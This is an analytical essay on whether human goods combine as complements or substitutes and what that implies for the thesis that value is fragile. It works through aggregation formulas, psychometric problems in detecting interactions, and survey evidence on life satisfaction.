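# Do People Judge Goods as Complements or Substitutes? The Evidence and What It Says About the Fragility of Value

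## The fragility thesis and what it means for goods to be complements

The fragility thesis is the claim that human value has several dimensions, and that losing any one of them would leave the future with almost no value. A good here is anything that makes a life or a world better for its own sake, such as pleasure, knowledge or friendship. The thesis is much stronger than the claim, which most people would grant, that a future without friendship is worse than one with it. If the thesis is true, a civilisation could have unimaginable amounts of pleasure and knowledge and still have almost no value because it lacked some other good.

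Whether that could be so depends partly on how goods combine. Two goods are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, as tea can for coffee. They are complements when each adds more value when the other is present, as a left shoe does with a right one. Economists have long had precise terms for these relations, and psychologists, health economists and experimental philosophers have since collected a fair amount of evidence on how people weigh health against income, or pleasure against contact with reality. A further question is how far these judgements bear on idealized values, the ones people would hold with full information and after ideal reflection.

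### Yudkowsky's three cases

The thesis takes its name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay mostly about what kind of mind will shape the future. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, holds that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that steer it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise them. To show how little has to go wrong, he imagines minds that inherit nearly all of human value but lack one part of it.

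The first mind lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it forever. The second knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery or found the perfect lover, but it has done neither. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they want, though nothing they experience is real. The third makes genuine discoveries, but nothing in that future is conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

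Each case involves two steps. The first is that a powerful mind that gives no weight to some good will produce a future without it. The second is that such a future is worth almost nothing, however much else it contains. Only the second step is about how goods combine, and a person can accept the first while rejecting the second. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, for example, might call the endlessly replayed experience a triumph. The background arguments Yudkowsky points to mostly concern the first step, for instance why a superintelligence would not come to share the human dislike of repetition. He relies on readers' reactions to the cases for the second step, which is one reason to find out how people react to them.

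He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as his top three candidates, though he calls making any such list a fool's errand. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. In that essay, losing one of the three costs the future "most" of its expected value, whereas in *Value is Fragile* the future "becomes null". Evidence that such a loss would remove 60% of the value wouldn't show that it would remove 99.99%.

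### Value as a product

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest one in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025. The essay is about how wide a range of futures would come close to the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, so that one low score drags down the whole. A world of happy and free clones would do well on happiness and autonomy but badly on diversity, and might fall far short of ideal for that reason alone.

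Their toy model takes N independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and multiplies them. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product is 1/2^N, which shrinks fast. With five factors the mean is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile reaches 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which stands in for the best feasible future, reaches about 0.48. So a future better than three quarters of the alternatives gets about 7% of what the best one gets. (Elsewhere in the essay "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile. That raises the toy figure to about 0.64 and makes the 7% about 5%.)

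If the model averaged the same five numbers instead of multiplying them, the mean would be 0.5, the 75th percentile about 0.59 and the 99.9th about 0.87. The future at the 75th percentile would then have roughly 68% of the value of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. About 70% of futures would pass that test under averaging, compared with about 1.5% under multiplication.

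They also list six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78 and the product is 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would multiply the product by thirty.

The toy model's result also depends on the factors being independent, not only on their being multiplied. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any one of them. If all five factors always took the same value, the mean product would be 1/6, more than five times the 1/32 expected when they are independent. A sceptic could therefore accept that the factors multiply but dispute that they are independent, arguing that a society wise enough to get one thing right will tend to get others right too.

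Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future has value p if having it for certain is as good as a gamble with probability p of the best future and extinction otherwise. This gives a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful as well as the order. It also makes very low values hard to accept. In their summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, they describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free, war is gone and the Earth is restored. They then consider swapping it for a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions are strongly against the swap. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, but anyone who treats ordinary judgement as evidence has to count it against their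 view.

A future can fall far short of the best feasible one without being bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse warned that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value can sound barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and might far exceed all the good there has been so far. Yudkowsky's failed futures, by contrast, are dull, pointless and close to worthless even by today's standards, and nobody would mourn them.

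Most of the factors in the model are not goods in the sense above. Many are challenges a civilisation could fail, such as deciding how to treat digital minds, how many people there should be, and who gets the resources of space. Total utilitarianism values a world by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill count even this theory as multiplicative, because the sum can be barely above zero in a vast future filled with the wrong kind of being. The sum equals the number of beings times their average wellbeing, so a theory can add across people and multiply across dimensions. Calling values "additive" therefore means little without specifying what is being added.

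In the part of the essay closest to everyday experience, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider individual lives. They list physical health, mental health, relationships and material comfort, and imagine people who do well on all but one of these because of, say, chronic pain or severe depression. Such people are "just one problem away from the best feasible life today", yet their overall wellbeing "might be much closer to that of the median life" than to that of people who do well on every factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer no data for this conjecture.

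Data could test it, but a large drop would not be enough, because an additive rule that gives freedom from pain a heavy weight also predicts one. Unlike the additive rule, the product rule predicts that pain lowers a life's value more, in absolute terms, the better the rest of the life is. Suppose chronic pain halves one factor. Under the product rule, a life at 0.8 loses 0.4 and a life at 0.2 loses 0.1, whereas under the additive rule both lose the same amount. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

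### One formula for adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

Economists have a formula that contains the additive rule, the multiplicative rule and everything in between:

V = (sum of w_i x_i^r)^(1/r)

Here x_i is the level of good i and w_i is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The parameter r, which can be any number up to 1, determines how easily the goods replace one another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is low when goods are hard to replace. With total value held constant, the elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two goods changes when the rate at which one trades for the other changes by one percent.

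When r is 1, V is a weighted average, the elasticity is infinite and the goods are perfect substitutes. As r approaches 0, V approaches the weighted geometric mean, which is the product of the goods with each raised to the power of its weight, and the elasticity approaches 1. As r falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity approaches 0 and V approaches the level of whichever good is scarcest, as with shoes, where a second left shoe adds nothing without a second right one.

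Take two equally weighted goods, one at level 1 and the other at 0.01, and then let the second fall to zero:

| r | Elasticity | V at levels 1 and 0.01 | V at levels 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted average) | infinite | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0, as a limit (geometric mean) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| minus infinity, as a limit (minimum) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

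In the last column, value vanishes only when the elasticity is 1 or less. If r is positive, the missing good contributes nothing to the sum, but the other term remains and V equals 0.5^(1/r). If r is negative, x^r grows without limit as x approaches zero, so the sum does too, and raising it to the negative power 1/r brings V down to zero. In the third row, where the elasticity is 1.11, a thousandth of the value remains, which most people would call "almost no value". The thesis can therefore hold at an elasticity slightly above 1, but not at an elasticity of 2 with equal weights, where a quarter of the value remains.

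When the elasticity is exactly 1, V is the geometric mean, and enough of one good can make up for any shortage of the other, unless the other is at zero. If the second good is stuck at 0.01, raising the first to 100 brings V back up to 1. When the elasticity is below 1, this is no longer true. At 0.5, for example, V never gets past 0.02, however much of the first good there is. So the product rule by itself doesn't prevent plenty of one good from compensating for a near absence of another. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, plenty of one good can't compensate because each factor is capped at 1, which means the product can never exceed the lowest factor.

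Their product also differs from the geometric mean, which, with equal weights, is the sixth root of the product of the six factors. For the six scores above, the product is 0.021 and the geometric mean is about 0.53. Both rules rank any two certain futures in the same order, and both give zero when any factor is zero. But the flawed future loses nearly all its value under the product rule and only about half under the geometric mean. Knowing the elasticity isn't enough to decide which rule is right. We also need a cardinal scale, and so some way to measure the sizes of differences in value, such as the gambles against extinction.

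### Diminishing returns, complementarity and preconditions

On a natural reading, Yudkowsky's three cases differ in structure, though they seem alike, and only the one about feelings without real objects involves complements in the ordinary sense.

What goes wrong in the endless replay is that the second showing adds little and the billionth adds nothing. That is diminishing returns to a single good, and no other good needs to come into it. A simple rule with this feature is V = √x₁ + √x₂. Someone with a lot of pleasure and little knowledge should, on this rule, go after knowledge next, because a little of the scarce good adds more. But the pleasure contributes the same amount whatever the level of knowledge, and a life with no knowledge at all keeps everything that pleasure gave it. (One could instead treat variety as a good in its own right that multiplies the worth of each experience,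 and then the case does involve complements. The story alone doesn't decide between these readings.)

Diminishing returns can lead people to prefer balanced lives even if they don't believe that value is fragile. In *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2019) describes a "balancing" view on which a good counts for more, relative to another, the less of it a life already contains. On this view, the best available life for most people in most circumstances is a mixed one. But Hurka notes that an immense amount of pleasure could still, in theory, make a life ideal with no knowledge or achievement in it.

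The feeling of discovery without any discovery is a better example of a missing complement. Philosophical work on such cases goes back to G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, on which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. Derek Parfit applied the principle to wellbeing when he suggested that pleasure without such things as knowledge or love, or those things without pleasure, might have "little or no value". Hurka distinguishes a radical hybrid theory, on which each element has no value without the other, from a moderate one, on which each has some value alone and the combination adds more.

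In the formula, radical theories have an elasticity of 1 or less, and moderate ones have a finite elasticity above 1. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weights, V is x₁/4 + x₂/4 + √(x₁x₂)/2. When both goods stand at 1, half the value comes from having them together. They are complements, since each adds more when the other is present, but a life with only one of them still keeps a quarter of the value. Showing that two goods interact therefore falls well short of showing that value is fragile.

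Hurka himself rejects the radical view and doubts the moderate one. Suppose Tiger Woods played golf only for the money, in a life otherwise full of pleasures. On a radical theory, his life is no better than if he had earned the same money counting blades of grass, which Hurka finds hard to accept. Aristotle took pleasure in what he wrongly believed was knowledge of the laws of motion, and Hurka thinks that pleasure was still significantly good. This case is close to Yudkowsky's second, though Aristotle was wrong about physics and not about his whole life, and Hurka reaches the opposite verdict. He thinks the value of these wholes may be just the sum of the values of their parts. His evidence is his own reaction to described cases, and philosophers on the other side rely heavily on the same kind of evidence.

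He also points out that hybrid theories prize pleasure taken in the poetry itself. A person who eats chocolate while reading poetry may have pleasure and poetry at the same time without enjoying the poetry. No formula that uses only the amount of each good captures this difference, so a study that records only how much pleasure and how much poetry a life contains could miss the complementarity entirely.

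Yudkowsky's example of discoveries with no one to enjoy them is different again, because consciousness there looks like a precondition for any value at all. One could write V = c × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃), where c is 1 if anybody is conscious and 0 if nobody is. When c is 0, nothing has value, even though the goods inside the bracket are perfect substitutes for one another. The dependence may also run in only one direction, since a conscious life could be worth a great deal without discoveries even if a discovery is worth nothing unless someone can appreciate it. And once somebody is conscious, more consciousness needn't add any value.

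The fragility thesis could therefore be true even if most goods simply add up, provided their value depends on a few preconditions. If people see no value in a universe without consciousness, that supports Yudkowsky's claim about consciousness, but it gives no reason to think that the values of knowledge and friendship multiply rather than add.

### Complements in value and complements in causation

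Some things in a life are part of what is good about it, and others only help to bring good things about. Friendship is, on most accounts, a constituent of a good life, while money is a cause. Health is also mostly a cause, because it helps people earn, travel and keep up with friends, though feeling well is presumably good in itself.

The causes of an outcome often multiply together. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite individual wealth, which is roughly lognormal, as one would expect if it were the product of many factors. Among people who want to be rich, those who score well on every factor end up hundreds of times wealthier than those who score well on most. This is good evidence about how people become wealthy, but it is no evidence about how wealth, or whatever it buys, combines with other goods once a person has it.

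Suppose that the amount of friendship in a life equals health times free time, because seeing people takes both, and that the value of the life is friendship plus pleasure, so these two goods are not complements. A researcher who measured health and free time and asked people how good their lives were would still find a strong interaction between the two, and might report that the components of a good life are complements. The interaction is real, but it comes from how people keep friends rather than from how goods combine to make a life valuable.

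Chronic pain, the example in Moorhouse and MacAskill's conjecture, is bad in itself and also deprives people of sleep, work and company. If people with chronic pain rate their lives far below the lives of people who are well, the reason may be that pain reduces the value of everything else in their lives, as a multiplicative rule implies. But it may also be that several separate goods are low at once, in which case an additive rule predicts the low rating too. Losses tend to occur together in real lives, whereas a thought experiment can stipulate that only one good is lost. The person in the experience machine, for example, loses contact with reality but no pleasant feelings.

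## Which kinds of data can tell complements from substitutes

Suppose someone ranks a thousand possible lives from worst to best, and every life contains some pleasure and some knowledge. The ranking can't reveal whether the person multiplies the two goods or adds a separate value for each. If a life's value is pleasure times knowledge, the logarithm of that value is the logarithm of pleasure plus the logarithm of knowledge. Taking logarithms never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so someone who multiplies the goods and someone who adds their logarithms would produce the same ranking.

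Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, made this point about a psychological theory that predicts performance by multiplying learning, drive and incentive. If we know only the order of the performances, the theory is equivalent to an additive one, "provided all values are positive". This condition matters here because the fragility thesis is about goods at zero.

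The same holds for the other rules in the elasticity formula. Raising V to the power r turns it into a sum with one term for each good. Without an independent measure of how much pleasure or knowledge a life contains, researchers can scale each good so that a ranking that fits one elasticity fits another just as well.

### What a ranking does reveal

Researchers can learn more from a ranking when the goods come in fixed units. Suppose lives differ only in how many hours a week are spent with friends and how many are spent learning. Someone who judges a life by multiplying the two numbers is indifferent between 4 hours with friends and 1 learning, 2 and 2, and 1 and 4, while someone who adds them prefers 4 and 1 to 2 and 2. From enough of these points of indifference, a researcher can work out the elasticity of substitution, and so whether any amount of one good could make up for having none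 of the other.

But even a complete ranking in fixed units leaves open whether one good raises the marginal value of the other, that is, what a little more of it adds. Here are three ways to score the same lives, with x for hours with friends and y for hours of learning:

| Value of a life | What a second hour with friends adds when y = 1 | What it adds when y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 | 2 |
| log₂x + log₂y | 1 | 1 |
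| −1/(xy) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three scores rank lives identically and have an elasticity of 1. But learning makes time with friends more valuable in the top row, has no effect on its value in the middle row, and makes it less valuable in the bottom row.

A ranking also doesn't show how much value is lost when a good is missing. Someone who ranks every life without friends below every life with friends could still think the worst life on the list has 90% of the value of the best.

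To tell whether the values of goods add or multiply, a researcher needs to know how much people value bundles, not just how they rank them. In Tversky's example, a shopper states the most they would pay for various bundles of bread, wine and beer. If the researcher uses these prices only to rank the bundles, the rankings still won't distinguish a sum from a product. Treating the prices as amounts makes it possible to tell them apart, but the researcher must then defend the assumption that the prices measure value.

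### Interactions that rescaling removes

Ratings are the most common numbers of this kind. Suppose people rate four lives as follows:

| | No knowledge | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No friendship | 1 | 3 |
| Friendship | 3 | 9 |

Suppose people rate a life with neither friendship nor knowledge 1, a life with just one of them 3, and a life with both 9. Friendship then adds 2 points to a life without knowledge and 6 points to a life with it. This interaction fits a product rule perfectly, since each good triples the rating. But the base-3 logarithms of these ratings are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and on that scale friendship adds 1 either way. If people's ratings rise faster than the value they see in the lives, the goods may simply add up. Changing the 3s to 6s also preserves the order of the ratings but reverses the interaction, so that friendship adds 5 points without knowledge and 3 with it.

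Now suppose the ratings look like this:

| | No knowledge | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No friendship | 0 | 0 |
| Friendship | 0 | 1 |

Any rescaling that preserves order gives the three equal ratings the same new number and the fourth a higher one. Friendship will still add nothing without knowledge and something with it, so no such rescaling can make these goods additive.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) sorted interactions in this way for memory researchers, who measure how often people answer correctly but want to know the quality of the information in memory. In one example, people seem to forget faster in one condition than in another. The difference in forgetting could be real, absent or reversed, depending on the curve that connects memory to correct answers. If researchers know only that the curve always rises, they can safely interpret an interaction only when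 the lines on a graph of the results cross or touch.

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use the example of a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The effect of adding 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed if one measures time, but not if one measures speed. They also found that few psychologists think about this. Only four of the 100 students and academics who answered their questionnaire recognized an interaction that rescaling could remove. Of 66 significant interactions in a 2008 volume of a journal on ageing, they classed only four as clearly non-removable. A published interaction between health and friendship, for example, is therefore weak evidence of complementarity until someone has checked from its shape whether rescaling could remove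 it.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects in a 2-by-2 design is always uninterpretable. With ratings of 1, 3, 3 and 9, each good raises the average rating by 4 points, but the interaction, measured the same way, is only 2, so the rule makes it uninterpretable. With ratings of 0, 0, 0 and 1, all three effects are 0.5, so the interaction is a borderline case.

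The fragility thesis predicts lines that touch but don't cross, because on that view a missing good leaves the other goods with nothing to add. Lines cross only if a good helps in one setting and harms in another, as when pleasure makes a kind act better and a cruel one worse. Birnbaum (1974) remarks in *Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* that everyone agrees on rejecting the additive rule when lines cross.

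Wagenmakers and colleagues call touching lines "borderline nonremovable" because a researcher has to show that the equal ratings really are equal, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that. If the true ratings were 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, a rescaling could remove the interaction, but only by making the step from 0 to 0.1 as large as the step from 0.1 to 1. Few people would believe that about a rating scale, so the amount of stretching needed to make ratings additive is also some evidence about whether the interaction is real.

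### Testing a rule from order alone

David Krantz and Amos Tversky worked out in 1971 how to test such rules using only the order of the outcomes. With three levels of each good, they had a further test, known as double cancellation, which Loftus illustrates with numbers like these (the labels here are about lives rather than memory):

| Friendship | Little knowledge | Some knowledge | Much knowledge |
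|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

High friendship with some knowledge beats medium friendship with much knowledge (0.70 against 0.65), and medium friendship with little knowledge beats low friendship with some (0.45 against 0.35). If the goods add up, we can add these two inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, so high friendship with little knowledge must beat low friendship with much. It does, by 0.50 to 0.40, so the table passes this test. Scoring friendship 0, 4 or 6 and knowledge 0, 2 or 3 gives sums in the same order as the values in the table.

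Changing the 0.40 to 0.55 means that no rescaling will make the goods additive, even though more of either good still raises the rating in every row and column.

However, passing the test doesn't favour a sum over a product, because the two rules imply the same constraints on order when all values are positive. Tversky warns that if a study of three goods holds any one of them fixed, a rule that multiplies all three makes the same predictions about order as one that multiplies one good by the sum of the other two. Researchers have to vary all three at once to tell these rules apart. The difference matters for fragility because the second rule resembles the case where one good is a precondition and the others are substitutes.

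Tests of order may not work best in practice, either. Emery and Barron generated artificial data from known rules in three dimensions. Fitting numerical models to the data identified the right rule more often than checking axioms did, contrary to what Krantz and Tversky had expected.

### Why a close fit proves little

Fitting models can also mislead, because additive models fit almost everything. The classic account is a 1974 review by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan of linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of ingredients. Dawes had already made the argument in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). Computer simulations showed that a weighted sum closely tracks many other rules, provided that more of each ingredient means more of the outcome whatever the levels of the others. Dawes calls such relationships "conditionally monotone" in *The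 Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Most rules anyone would propose for combining goods meet this condition.

One of his examples is an experiment in which people estimated the worth of ellipses. The experimenters had assigned each ellipse a value from its size (i), eccentricity (j) and greyness (k), using the rule ij + jk + ik. Every term is a product, so an ellipse at zero on two of the features would be worth nothing. Yet adding up the three features gave scores that correlated 0.97 with the true values. The participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with those values.

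Measurement error makes complements even harder to detect. Dawes and a colleague took an outcome that is 1 when two ingredients both pass a threshold and 0 otherwise, which is the 0, 0, 0, 1 pattern again. As they added error to the measurements of the ingredients, the sharp corner in the boundary between ones and zeros rounded off, and the boundary eventually approached a straight line. A survey with one rough question about friendship and another about health could therefore suggest that their effects simply add, even if the true rule required enough of both.

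Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, found the same problem in real data. He fitted additive models to five sets of results that he knew were not additive, and the correlations ranged from 0.964 to 0.9997. In one experiment, people judged the average greyness of two chips. The effect of changing one chip varied more than twofold depending on the shade of the other, but the additive model's correlation was still 0.983.

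Fitting both rules and comparing how well they fit can pick the wrong one. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, constructed ratings that followed a product rule exactly, yet the additive model fit them better (0.930 versus 0.899). He then constructed perfectly additive ratings, and the multiplicative model fit better (0.998 versus 0.933). Plotting the ratings for every combination of ingredients showed the correct rule both times.

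### Absent goods, gambles and ratings one can trust

The most informative cases are those in which a good is absent. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, but zero has no logarithm, so the two rules can rank lives differently when a good is missing. If a life has no knowledge in it, an additive rule implies that more pleasure makes it better, while a product rule implies that more pleasure makes no difference. Researchers can ask people whether more pleasure would make such a life better, without assuming anything about the sizes of their ratings.

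An interaction that no rescaling removes still has to be interpreted carefully, because a one-way precondition such as consciousness also produces one. People might rate an unconscious world 0 with or without discoveries, and a conscious world 1 without them and 2 with them. A study has to include all four combinations to distinguish this from a case where each good is worthless without the other.

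Data on gambles can also tell complements from substitutes, because the odds people accept show how large they think differences in value are, though their attitude to risk may also affect the odds.

The remaining option is to find ratings whose differences can be taken at face value. Anderson bases his case for trusting ratings on what he calls the parallelism theorem. If people combine two things additively, if the effect of each is independent of the other, and if their ratings are a linear measure of their judgements, then the lines on the graph will be parallel. Parallel lines therefore support all three assumptions together, although two errors could cancel out. In another analysis of judgements of greyness, ratings gave parallel lines, while magnitude estimates, in which people assign numbers in proportion to what they perceive, did not. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens objected that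 the task itself imposed a bias.

A study of lives could use the same method, though people who rate greyness well may not rate the value of a life well. If ratings were parallel for one pair of goods but not for another over the same range of the scale, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the scale, since any rescaling that made the second pair's ratings parallel would make the first pair's ratings no longer parallel.

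### Floors, zeros and small samples

A rating of 0 usually means the lowest available answer rather than no value. Suppose someone adds up goods and thinks four lives are worth −5, −2, −2 and 1. On a scale that starts at 0, the recorded ratings would be 0, 0, 0 and 1. An additive view would then produce the pattern that supposedly no rescaling can remove. Loftus's argument explicitly assumes that no result sits at the floor or the ceiling. Studies of absent goods therefore need room at the bottom of the scale, for instance by including some lives that are clearly worse.

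The position of zero also affects how fragile value appears. With the earlier ratings of 1, 3, 3 and 9, if the bottom of the scale is worth nothing, a life with only one of the two goods has a third of the value of a life with both. If the bottom of the scale is worth 10, the values become 11, 13, 13 and 19, and the life with one good has 68% of the value of the life with both. If zero value lies at 3 on the scale, the life with one good is worth nothing. In all three cases, friendship adds 2 without knowledge and 6 with it. Reliable differences between ratings are therefore enough to establish complementarity, but testing the fragility thesis also requires a true zero.

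The multiplicative model went wrong in Birnbaum's example for the same reason. Fitting a product by taking logarithms treats the zero of each scale as a real zero. His constructed ratings ran from 15 to 36, but the product rule that generated them had its zero at 30.

Interactions also take far more data to detect than simple effects. Suppose friendship adds 2 points to a life without knowledge and 3 to a life with it, each person rates one life, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2. A study would need about two dozen people to have an 80% chance of detecting that friendship matters, and about 500 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore poor evidence that the values of goods simply add together. Having each person rate all four lives (with both goods, either one, or neither) helps, since it removes differences in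 how generously people rate.

The problem is harder in surveys. Busemeyer and Jones, in *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules*, examine the usual procedure, in which researchers measure two causes, multiply the scores and test whether the product improves the prediction. Multiplying the scores compounds their measurement errors. If two measures are unrelated and centred on their averages, and 70% of the variation in each is real rather than error, only about 49% of the variation in their product is real.

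### What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of life satisfaction | Whether a life domain matters more to people who do well in another | Whether the goods interact in value or only in causation, or what a life without one of them is worth |
| Ratings of described lives | Interactions that rescaling can't remove, if the study covers every combination | How much value is left, unless the scale has a true zero |
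| Choices between a missing good and more of an abundant one | The elasticity of substitution, and whether any amount on offer compensates | How large the loss of value is |
| Gambles | The sizes of differences, and a zero if one outcome has no value | The value of the goods separately from attitudes to risk |
| Experience machine experiments | Whether people give up pleasure to keep contact with reality | Whether a life in the machine is worth almost nothing or just somewhat less |
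| Intuitions about futures without consciousness or novelty | Whether people think one absence removes nearly all value | Whether the remaining goods multiply or add |

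## Surveys of life satisfaction and its parts

Since the 1970s, researchers have asked people how satisfied they are with life as a whole and with particular parts of life, or domains, such as health, work, family and income. Most analyses predict the overall answer from a weighted sum of the domain answers. Researchers who use a weighted sum assume that domains are substitutes. A few have checked this assumption by testing whether satisfaction with one domain adds more to overall satisfaction among people who are also satisfied with another, as it should if the domains are complements.

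### Domain satisfaction in Mexico and Catalonia

The economist Mariano Rojas made such a check in 2006, using a 2001 survey of 1,535 people in Mexico. The World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings* give his seven domains as health, economic situation, job, family, friendship, personal life and community. Among the 579 people in that comparison, the total of the seven had an association of 0.33 with life satisfaction. (Somebody with no job can't say how satisfied they are with it, so people who lack a domain altogether tend to drop out of totals like this one.)

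Rojas fitted four rules: a plain weighted sum, two versions that use logarithms, and the elasticity formula in a slightly more general form:

life satisfaction = (sum of w_i x_i^r)^(d/r)

The extra parameter d lets life satisfaction rise faster or slower when every domain improves together. The plain sum fitted about as well as the alternatives. Rojas still preferred the elasticity formula for understanding rather than predicting life satisfaction, because a sum fixes in advance how easily satisfaction with friends can replace satisfaction with work. The near-tie is weak evidence for the sum, because sums closely track most other rules.

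A team in Catalonia retested Rojas's formula on a larger sample. In 2005 it had surveyed 5,140 secondary school students aged 11 to 17, of whom 4,670 gave usable answers. The students rated their satisfaction with life and with ten domains from 0 to 10. The team combined the domains into four groups: security and relationships; health, standard of living and achievements; knowledge and leisure; and spirituality. It then compared a weighted sum, Rojas's formula, and a model with squared terms and interactions. Rojas's formula makes every pair of domains equally easy to trade off, while the model with interactions lets each pair differ.

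Many students gave their lives a 10, and some would presumably have gone higher if they could. To show how much this ceiling can distort results, the team simulated points around a straight line with a slope of 0.25 and recorded every value above 10 as 10. Ordinary regression estimated a slope of 0.17 and wrongly found a strong downward curve. A regression that allows for the ceiling estimated a slope of 0.23 and found no significant curve.

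In the students' answers, the model with squares and interactions fitted best with or without this correction, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Rojas's elasticity formula came second in ordinary regression, but the sum took second place after the correction, so at least part of the formula's apparent advantage came from the limit of the answer scale. A ceiling can also hide complements, because two good things together can't push an answer past 10. Ordinary regression found a significant negative interaction in these data, which the correction removed.

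After the correction, one of the six pairs of domain groups showed a positive interaction. Satisfaction with health, standard of living and achievements added more to life satisfaction for students who were also satisfied with their knowledge and leisure. The interaction was small, with a standardized estimate of 0.05, compared with 0.31 for the health group and 0.27 for knowledge and leisure. If we read these loosely as standard deviations, one more unit of satisfaction with the health group adds about 0.36 to life satisfaction for a student one unit above average on knowledge and leisure, and about 0.26 for a student one unit below.

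Under a product rule, health would add nothing for someone with no knowledge or leisure. Extended in a straight line, the estimates put that point about six standard deviations below the average, which is probably below the bottom of the 0–10 scale. The interaction could be larger than it looks, because answers to the two questions on knowledge and leisure were not very consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.49, compared with 0.81 for the health group). Multiplying scores compounds their errors, as Busemeyer and Jones pointed out, so perhaps only half of the variation in this product was real. But a modest rescaling could also remove the interaction.

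### The full life and the sum of its parts

The best-known claim that a good life exceeds the sum of its parts comes from positive psychology. Martin Seligman, a founder of the field, distinguished three routes to happiness: pleasure, engagement (being absorbed in what one does) and meaning (serving something larger than oneself). In *Orientations to Happiness and Life Satisfaction*, Peterson, Park and Seligman (2005) tested whether people who follow all three are more satisfied than the separate effects of each would predict. In an online questionnaire, 845 adult volunteers answered six items on each route, such as "life is short—eat dessert first" for pleasure, and five on life satisfaction.

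They entered the predictors in four steps and recorded how much of the variation in life satisfaction each step explained:

| Step | Added share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age, education, marriage and other background | 0.066 |
| Pleasure, engagement and meaning | 0.116 |
| The three pairwise interactions | 0.004 (not significant) |
| The three-way interaction | 0.006 |

The three-way interaction was statistically significant, but Peterson and colleagues call it small in absolute size. It explains about a twentieth as much as the three routes do separately. They still conclude that the "full life", high on all three, predicts satisfaction "somewhat beyond the sum of its parts", and that the "empty life", low on all three, predicts notably less.

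They support this with a graph on which people near the top of all three scales report the most satisfaction and people near the bottom of all three report the least. But any additive rule predicts the same order, because someone who gains a little from each of three things is best off with all of them and worst off with none. To show an effect beyond the sum, the graph would need to include the satisfaction that an additive rule predicts for each group.

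The coefficients don't settle the matter, because some of them must be misprints. A 2013 reprint gives negative coefficients for pleasure, engagement and meaning, although all three correlate positively with life satisfaction (0.17, 0.30 and 0.26). It gives the three-way coefficient as −2.50. A standardized coefficient that large could add as little as 0.006 only if the other predictors almost completely determined the three-way term, but Peterson and colleagues report that the overlap among their predictors was well within acceptable limits. The sign matters because their interpretation requires the three-way term to raise satisfaction for people high on all three and lower it for people low on all three. When scores are deviations from the average, a positive coefficient has this effect and a negative one has the opposite effect.

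A follow-up with sixteen times as many people gives a clearer answer. In *Pursuit of pleasure, engagement, and meaning*, Schueller and Seligman (2010) analysed data from 13,565 visitors to a website that offers psychological questionnaires. They combined life satisfaction, happiness and current positive feelings into one score, and the three-way interaction between pleasure, engagement and meaning was again significant. They took this to mean that high levels of all three together add to well-being beyond their separate effects.

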